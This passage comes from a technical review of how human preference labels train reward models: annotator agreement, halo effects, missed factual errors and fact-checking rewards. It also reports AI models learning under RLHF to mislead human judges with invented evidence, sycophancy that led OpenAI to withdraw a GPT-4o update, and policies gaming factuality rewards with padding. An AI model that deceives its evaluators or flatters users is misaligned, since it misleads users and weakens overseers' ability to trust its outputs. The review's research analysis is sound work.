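| Attribute | First collection | After improvements | After final filtering | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
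| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

Ratings for coherence and complexity vary only about half as much as those for helpfulness, which may partly explain why people seem unable to agree on these two attributes. The average coherence rating is 3.64 out of 4. A rough calculation from the final kappas and standard deviations suggests that annotators typically differed by a little under one point on both coherence and helpfulness.

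The low kappa still matters, because a reward model can't learn to recognize incoherence from a dataset that contains hardly any. The developer would need to include some incoherent answers, since more careful annotators would not fix this problem.

### Agreement gained by discarding labels

Kappa for correctness rose from 0.472 to 0.793, but not all of the increase reflects better judgment. Keeping the three ratings that agree most raises kappa even when the ratings contain no information. If five annotators chose between answers A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping three matching labels for each pair would give a perfect kappa of 1.

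The effect is weaker on a longer scale but has the same direction. Keeping only the three closest ratings can also remove the best labels. Suppose five annotators rate an answer's correctness as 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. The three closest ratings are 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.7, whereas all five average 2.6. The two annotators who gave it 1 may be the only ones who looked up the facts.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows how much selection can raise kappa without any annotator changing a label. Kappa for the raw comparisons was 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pairs on which those three still differed by more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878.

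Selection seemed to make the labels more useful for training. For the Bradley-Terry model that started from a regression model, keeping the high-disagreement pairs lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using every label instead of only the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. These differences are small, and RewardBench designates a better answer for every pair, so they are weak evidence about pairs on which people reasonably disagree. For an attribute like creativity, selection may discard differences in taste along with mistakes.

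Published agreement figures are hard to compare across projects because some are raw percentages and others are corrected for chance. OpenAI reported that the annotators who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. These percentages can't be compared directly with another project's kappa of 0.793 because they include chance agreement, and two people who choose between two answers at random will agree half the time. If we ignore ties, 72.6% corresponds to an unweighted kappa of (0.726 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.45, and 77.3% to about 0.55.

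Even the converted figures aren't strictly comparable with HelpSteer2's. OpenAI's annotators ranked answers instead of rating them, the mix of good and bad answers differed, and a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. HelpSteer2's figures from before the filtering are better for comparison than its final ones.

### Why helpfulness and correctness are hard to tell apart

Annotators can agree closely on two attributes without distinguishing between them. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, up from 0.85 in HelpSteer. A linear prediction from helpfulness therefore accounts for 89% of the variance in correctness (0.943² ≈ 0.89). The two ratings of an answer typically differ by only about 0.4 points. A reward model trained on these ratings will have little opportunity to learn to recognize answers that look helpful but are false, or that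 are true but useless.

The researchers believe that correctness drives helpfulness. They argue that because nearly all the answers were coherent, factual accuracy mattered more in deciding which ones helped. This is plausible, but a *halo effect* would produce the same correlation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920 and quotes a common definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". An annotator who likes an answer may mark it as correct without checking.

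Two other explanations are more mundane. Correctness still includes completeness, as in HelpSteer, so an answer that skips half the task loses points on both scales. Averaging three similar ratings also removes random noise found in HelpSteer's single ratings, which could raise the correlation even if people judge the same way.

The published figures suggest that annotators' errors on the two attributes are correlated. If an annotator's errors on helpfulness were unrelated to their errors on correctness, then by a standard formula for measurement error, with three annotators and kappas of about 0.79, the average ratings for the two attributes could correlate at no more than about 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher. A halo effect could be responsible, but annotators could also be overlooking mistakes, such as a false date, and so reasonably rating the answer too high on both scales.

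HelpSteer2's form gave some help in separating these possibilities. Annotators could tick one box for incorrect information and another for missing information. They also recorded how confident they were about correctness, using "not confident" only when they couldn't verify key information. If annotators relied on their overall impression of an answer when they lacked knowledge (a halo effect), helpfulness and correctness ratings should be more closely related where they were not confident. Comparing the two groups would be a simple first check, though answers that are hard to verify may differ in other ways too.

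### A test for a halo effect

A stronger test changes one attribute of an answer and leaves the other alone. Suppose that the prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened and how it affected shipping. The developer writes four answers with the same content, except that two give the correct year, 1869, and two give 1859. One answer in each pair is clear and the other rambles. Each annotator sees only one version, and rates its helpfulness and its factual accuracy, with completeness left out of the definition. The ratings for accuracy might then look like this:

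| Version | Accuracy without a halo | Accuracy with a halo |
|---|---|---|
| 1869, clear | 4 | 4 |
| 1869, rambling | 4 | 3 |
| 1859, clear | 2 | 3 |
| 1859, rambling | 2 | 2 |

The prose doesn't affect whether the year is right, so any difference in accuracy ratings between the clear and rambling versions is a halo effect. The same experiment tests NVIDIA's explanation. If the clear answer gets a lower helpfulness rating with the wrong year than with the right one, correctness drives helpfulness. Both effects may exist, and the experiment would measure the size of each. It would need many prompts, since raters might be unusually familiar with one canal.

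Half the annotators should also receive a reliable source. If the prose affects accuracy ratings only when annotators have no source, they are probably judging facts they can't check by the quality of the writing, and the developer should give them evidence. If the prose affects ratings even when annotators have a source, the developer could have different people rate each attribute. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used one group for specific errors and another for overall quality. Using separate raters keeps a helpfulness rating from influencing an accuracy rating, but someone who rates only accuracy can still be swayed by the prose.

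*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* runs this type of experiment on language models by asking a model to rate one attribute of an item, then repeating the request with a favorable or unfavorable description of an unrelated attribute. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model evaluated business models with an added sentence naming Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person as a backer. The famous names shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that replacing people with a language model will get rid of halo effects.

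### What later collections changed

NVIDIA gathered the comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings, but released them later. The guidelines tell annotators to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to search the internet when they are unsure of a fact. These guidelines make each comparison easier to interpret, although it still records only one overall judgment.

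The next collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was much larger and relied on specialists. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs. Annotators for science and engineering prompts needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience in software engineering, and those for prompts in other languages had to be fluent in them. They could use search engines to check facts but could not use language models. Their written justifications were shorter than before, at one or two sentences.

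HelpSteer3's guidelines also list helpfulness last, where HelpSteer2's listed it first, and define it as an overall rating that accounts for all the other attributes. An annotator who considers the facts before judging the response overall may be less prone to a halo effect. But this definition makes correctness part of helpfulness, so a high correlation between the two would no longer be evidence of anything. The guidelines also tie the strength of each comparison to the difference in helpfulness, so the comparisons aren't an independent check on the ratings.

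After the same kind of filtering as before, kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and engineering, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages, with an overall value of 0.890. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 0.878 of HelpSteer2-Preference. The closer comparison is probably 0.843, since their analysis includes pairs with an average preference of zero. The lower figure for other languages doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were worse. A different company managed them, and they gave fewer strong preferences. By the same rough calculation as before, they differed from each other by about as many points as the other annotators did.

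Reward models trained on this data were better overall. The best one scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs differing only by small errors, compared with 77.3% for a model trained from the same base on HelpSteer2-Preference. The specialists agreed closely on code, but a reward model trained only on the code comparisons chose the correct solution 54.8% of the time in the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues point out that their guidelines asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark measures only correctness.

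Length was another source of confusion. On RM-Bench, a reward model trained on the three English subsets preferred the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but its accuracy fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the other languages, whose annotators had the lowest kappa, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

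## How well human labels measure truthfulness

An annotator can quickly see whether an answer is fluent and confident. To find out whether it is true, the annotator has to pick out the claims, then find a source and read it, which can take longer than reading the answer. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators that a truthful answer contains accurate information, but this instruction doesn't make the claims any faster to check.

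A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an annotator compares a true answer in a cautious tone with a false one in a confident tone. With probability *c* the annotator checks the facts and chooses the true answer. Otherwise the annotator goes by tone and chooses the confident answer with probability *q*. The true answer then wins with probability

$$P=c+(1-c)(1-q).$$

If the false answer sounds more confident, and annotators check a fifth of the time and otherwise prefer the confident answer 70% of the time, the probability *P* that they choose the true answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.44. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels scores the false answer 0.24 points higher. Hiring more annotators makes the estimate of *P* more precise but doesn't raise it, and taking a majority vote among five of them lowers the true answer's chance of winning to 39%. Annotators would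 have to check at least 29% of the pairs for the true answer to get the higher score.

Real annotators don't follow such a simple rule, but experiments since 2023 have measured how often they miss errors and how much an answer's tone sways them.

### How much factual errors count in an overall score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a single quality score reflects the errors in an answer. The researchers listed ten types of error that apply to almost any task. An answer can be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted or irrelevant. It can refuse a reasonable request, or exceed a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call. It can also be factually wrong, contradict itself, or misrepresent material in the prompt, which the researchers call inconsistency.

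One group of crowdworkers marked each type of error as present or absent. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Both groups judged 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four language models and the rest by people.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the quality score from the error marks. Each weight is the predicted drop in the score, in points, when that error is present. Refusal had the largest weight, while factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Four types of error had no weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the regression could hardly have detected their effect.

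The low weight for factuality could mean that the raters noticed false claims but didn't mind them much. It could also mean that the error marks were inaccurate, because noise in a predictor usually shrinks its weight. There is some evidence of noise, since agreement between annotators ranged from 0.94 for refusal down to 0.64 for factuality on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure. Either way, a reward model trained on the overall scores would learn much more about refusals than about false claims.

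Hosking and colleagues also showed annotators some answers that belonged to other prompts. Moving an answer to a different prompt doesn't make it less accurate, so its factuality marks shouldn't change. Annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant and inconsistent with the prompt, and they didn't mark them down for repetition or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. They had been told that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality, so this looks like a halo effect that occurred despite clear instructions.

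The instructions also asked annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median annotator earned over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes checking both answers for a list of error types. That left little time to look things up.

The annotators who marked errors then also gave an overall score. Their scores correlated more closely with the errors than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors first primed the annotators to take them into account. If so, a developer could make overall labels more sensitive to truth just by changing the order of the questions. But the first group's scores were compared with their own error marks, while the other group's scores were compared with marks made by different people. Someone who dislikes an answer may both report more errors and give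 it a low score, so a halo effect could also explain the closer correlation.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change the style of five models' answers. Each instruction asked for one of four styles: a cautious and uncertain tone, an authoritative and persuasive tone, simple language, or complex language. Crowdworkers saw 1,500 answers but not the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully annotated 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

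| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught no more than about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, 57% in cautious answers and 9% in assertive ones. They marked the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. Cautious answers may have contained the fewest errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would have learned to treat caution as a sign of error.

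The results for inconsistency are similar. Annotators only need to compare the answer with the prompt to find this kind of error, but evidently they don't always do so. Crowdworkers marked 2.6% of assertive answers as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

The researchers' own figures are less certain than they look in the table. The percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference in true error rates between the two tones could be due to chance. The researchers also knew the hypothesis and could easily recognize an assertive answer, which may have biased their labels. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size depends on how strict the researchers were. The models date from 2023, and today's models probably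 make fewer mistakes on such simple tasks.

People also rated assertive answers higher in overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may sound assertive because they are good. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that this kind of training makes models more assertive, because the two models differed in other ways.

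### Labels that favor agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user, a behavior known as sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each pair, GPT-4 recorded which answer was more truthful, better written, closer to the user's beliefs, and so on for 23 features. The researchers then modeled the annotators' choices as

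$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters when the others stay the same. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

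No single feature changed annotators' probability of preferring an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Annotators also favored answers that GPT-4 judged truthful.

Annotators' preferences for truthful answers and for answers that agree with the user conflict only when the user is wrong. Suppose that truthfulness and agreement each raise an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a log-odds weight of 0.24. If the user is right, the weights add, and an answer that is true and agrees with the user beats one that does neither 62% of the time. If the user is wrong, the weights cancel, and the annotator is as likely to choose the false answer that agrees with the user as the true one that doesn't.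 A reward model trained on these labels would then learn no preference for the true answer when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer corrections to convincing false answers, using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that eating carrots improves night vision. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers then chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed convincingly. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

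This was a severe test, because the researchers had sampled 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and the crowdworkers weren't allowed to use the internet. The results therefore indicate how unaided people cope with a persuasive model, but are weak evidence of how often ordinary labels reward falsehoods. On the other hand, the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who did might be harder to convince of the truth.

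The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 did worse when the correction came without an explanation. It scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer above even an explained correction 45% of the time. The 95% figure may partly reflect a reasonable preference for explanations. The reward model also seems to have learned more about truth than these figures show, because best-of-*n* sampling with it selected fewer sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation.

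A later analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that human labels reward agreement with the user less than this work might imply. It examined three datasets of human choices, using a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

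| Dataset | People choosing | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The difference between "more" and "less" is 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of it comes from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the differences are 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally like agreement.

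But the datasets differ a great deal when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena's users clearly preferred validation, with a difference of 23.4 points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back. The size of the problem therefore depends on who is judging and what the developer asks them to do, so a developer shouldn't assume that one dataset's bias will carry over to another.

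Even if labels reward agreement only when the user is right, a reward model can learn to reward agreement with users who are wrong. This can happen when most users in the dataset are right, because rewarding all agreement then predicts the labels fairly well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing a dataset by the validity of users' claims and reweighting it to include enough cases where the right answer disagrees with the user. They didn't train a model on these labels, so the effect on a policy is inferred. Their grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items, and all its mistakes were answers it wrongly flagged as inappropriate agreement.

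Using a language model as the judge may not remove the bias. In the same study, Claude Opus wrote grading criteria for 20 values that the researchers expected to encourage agreement. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although the request hadn't mentioned sycophancy. Policies trained on criteria that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on criteria that emphasized the opposites. The effect is small, especially since the researchers chose the values to produce it, but it went in the same direction for all 20.

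### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

User feedback differs from annotators' labels in ways that affect how well it measures truthfulness. Developers can pay annotators to check facts, give them instructions and reject careless work, but they have no such control over users who click a thumbs-up button. Those users usually see only one answer, and they may like it because it agrees with what they already believe. Votes on Chatbot Arena fall somewhere in between, because users write their own prompts but compare two answers.

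The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product, and it involved user feedback. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Two days after the release, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and then took about a day to restore the previous version.

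OpenAI trained the model partly on users' clicks, then tested it before release in a trial whose measures included clicks and users' choices between answers. An answer that pleased users without helping them would do well in both training and the trial, a weakness that any developer's tests could share. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users in the trial liked it.

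This episode provides little evidence about paid annotators, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, came from their labels.

### Can training make errors harder to detect?

So far this section has covered how well people judge fixed answers. Training changes the answers, and a policy rewarded for convincing people might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they knew the right answer.

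In the reading task, the policy answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models, a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one based on human judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, the policy wrote code and earned a reward for passing two simple tests, similar to the checks people tend to run.

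People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the reading task and gave them three minutes per question, with the story available. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers and how often they were wrong overall.

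| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task, while the policies' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. They had not put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code.

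Wen and colleagues also found that the trained policies invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong options. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

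### The dispute over the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that serious faults in the training setup probably produced much of this effect. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute that the experiment shows what happens in a normal RLHF pipeline.

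They inspected the code for the reading task and found that the reward models received the question, the options and the policy's argument, but never the story. Without the story, a reward model can't check whether an argument is correct and can only judge how convincing it sounds. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the effect of leaving out the story.

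The policy also saw only a small part of each story during training, because the code cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text contained enough information to answer the question, and found that it did not for 86% to 88% of the examples. When they ran the original setup, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. If the policy can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize it, the policy can increase its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively.

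The critics then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, the critics kept the new model and the reasoning but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The new model and the reasoning were therefore enough to stop the decline, though the critics didn't test them separately. Access to the story made real improvement possible.

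Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human evaluation, its training with the task-specific reward model or its training on programs. For the programs, they found only a possible cause in the code, which had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's output to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. A policy can become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong, so without a human evaluation, nobody knows how convincing the repaired policy was in the 28% of cases where it was still wrong.

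According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. The researchers also pointed out that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software. They still described the misleading behavior as unintended, but accepted that the boundary is debatable.

This reply is reasonable for the reward model, because many annotators judge factual answers without a source. It is less convincing for the policy, because cutting the text that the policy reads doesn't simulate any limit on human judgment, and a developer who noticed the problem would normally fix it. The experiment is better evidence about training on questions that neither the policy nor the reward model can answer than about RLHF in general. Such questions do occur in practice, for example when users ask about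 obscure facts and annotators don't look them up.

The critique also does not apply to the measurement taken before the disputed reinforcement learning. Experienced readers who had the story in front of them approved between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers, and they would have approved about half by guessing. They had three minutes, which was too short to read the whole story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one in that time would have required reading more than 1,200 words a minute.

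### Missed errors in recent datasets

More recent work has found that even careful annotators miss many factual errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examines DeFacto, a dataset in which people had marked factual inconsistencies in summaries. The researchers reviewed the summaries themselves, with a language model suggesting possible errors for them to confirm or reject. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto's annotators had labeled consistent, 128 contained inconsistencies. The suggestions increased the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

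*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports the same weakness in medical text, where annotators on a first pass missed both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirmed. A language-model judge found more possible errors for the adjudicators to review but couldn't replace the first pass. Even the adjudicators sometimes failed to agree, perhaps because the decisions required knowledge and judgment as well as evidence.

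These studies suggest that a label of "no errors found" is weak evidence that an answer has no errors. They also suggest that showing labelers possible errors would be an easy way to improve the labels, since people can confirm an error more easily than they can find one.

More accurate models could make the labels less reliable even if the annotators stay the same. Suppose that annotators catch 20% of false answers and wrongly flag 2% of true ones. If 20 answers in 100 are false, the annotators flag 4 false answers and about 2 true ones. If only 5 in 100 are false, they flag 1 false answer and still about 2 true ones, so most of the answers they flag are true. A reward model trained on these labels would mostly learn what makes a true answer look suspicious.

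A developer can measure these rates by planting errors. The method is to take answers that experts have verified, change a date or a dose in some of them, and mix them into the annotators' ordinary work. If annotators catch a share *r* of the planted errors and wrongly flag a share *a* of the unchanged answers, and they flag a share *f* of ordinary answers, the true error rate is approximately

$$p=\frac{f-a}{r-a}.$$

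Because tone affects what annotators notice, the developer should measure *r* separately for cautious and confident answers. Suppose that annotators flag 5% of cautious answers and 2.5% of confident ones, so the confident answers appear to have half the error rate. Suppose also that annotators wrongly flag 1% of correct answers in either tone, but catch 30% of planted errors in cautious answers and only 10% in confident ones. The estimated true error rate is then about 14% for cautious answers and 17% for confident ones.

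Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes, so these estimates are rough. The correction also applies only to averages. A developer can use it to learn that the labels favor confident answers, but not to identify which unflagged answers are false, so the reward model still trains on the incorrect labels.

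## Rewarding truthfulness with evidence and fact checks

Annotators often lack the time to check claims. A developer can show them evidence so they can check faster, then train a reward model on their labels. Alternatively, software can look up an answer's claims during training and supply the reward directly.

### Showing annotators evidence or a critique

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers, so annotators could compare a claim with a quotation instead of searching for a source themselves. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) also showed people evidence for its factual answers. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that pointed out possible bugs in code to reviewers.

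Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini to test which kinds of help make human fact-checking more accurate. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the measure of confidence.

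| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence | 91.3% |

People working without help judged 71.3% of those 280 sentences correctly, while the AI judged 60.5% correctly. The last row implies that people who saw evidence judged roughly 85% correctly. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain from dividing the work may be slightly smaller on new ones.

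The evidence consisted of search results and quotations. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As people became more practiced, evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A developer who offers such help should therefore keep measuring whether it works.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

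Human checking is too slow to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. An automatic checker typically works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. A search system retrieves documents that bear on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the documents support the claim.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into a score, such as the share of claims that the documents support.

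FActScore (2023) applied this method to biographies. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used FActScore to choose the better of two answers and trained a policy directly on the resulting pairs. VeriScore (2024) extended the approach to other subjects by extracting only verifiable claims and checking them with web search.

Rewarding the share of true claims favors saying less. An answer about Marie Curie that makes ten claims, eight of them true, scores 0.8, while an answer with only two claims, both true, scores 1.0 even though it tells the user much less. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims are true, adding another claim raises the expected share only if the new claim's probability of being true is greater than *F*/*T*. After two true claims, adding a third with a 95% chance of being true lowers the expected score from 1.0 to about 0.98.

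Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to counteract this:

$$r=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B.$$

Here *F* is the number of claims that VeriScore finds support for, and *T* is the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the influence of detail and the comparison, respectively.

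Adding 1 to the denominator reverses the ranking in the Marie Curie example, since 8/11 is 0.73 and 2/3 is 0.67. But an answer with just three true claims would score 3/4, or 0.75, so the shorter answer would again score higher. The detail term can prevent this if its weight is large enough. With λ at 0.1, the first two terms add up to 0.95 for the ten-claim answer and 0.89 for the three-claim answer. With λ at 0.01, the three-claim answer still scores higher.

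The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of these terms. They averaged the results over six sets of questions that call for long answers, and GPT-4o judged which answers were more helpful.

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
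| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with λ at 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward term, the policy learned to add true but irrelevant facts instead of saying less. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the comparison term restored helpfulness and lowered precision by less than 2 points.

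The researchers also cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made these checks fast enough to use during training. But they relied on automatic judges throughout, and no people checked the results.

An independent study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It retrained the same Llama model with five factuality methods and compared them on a shared set of tests. Apart from one small gain and another that was an artifact of one-word answers, no method improved significantly on the model without factuality training. In a rerun of the reward above, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. But this rerun used a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added parameters, so it is weak evidence against the original result.

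The rerun also showed a side effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The trained model declined to answer 41% of the time, down from 81% before training. Its correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but its wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%. A likely reason is that the model earns no reward for admitting that it doesn't know.

Another of the five methods, FLAME (2024), ranks answers to factual questions by the share of their claims that are supported. Amatya and colleagues reproduced its gain in factuality, but not the claim that this gain comes without a loss of helpfulness. Their version won 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model, compared with 51.2% in the original paper.

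### Giving the whole answer one verdict

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, dropped the claim-by-claim score. Their reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once, which made the process two to four times faster than VeriScore. They compared this reward with two others on the model Qwen3-8B:

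| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| A language model's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

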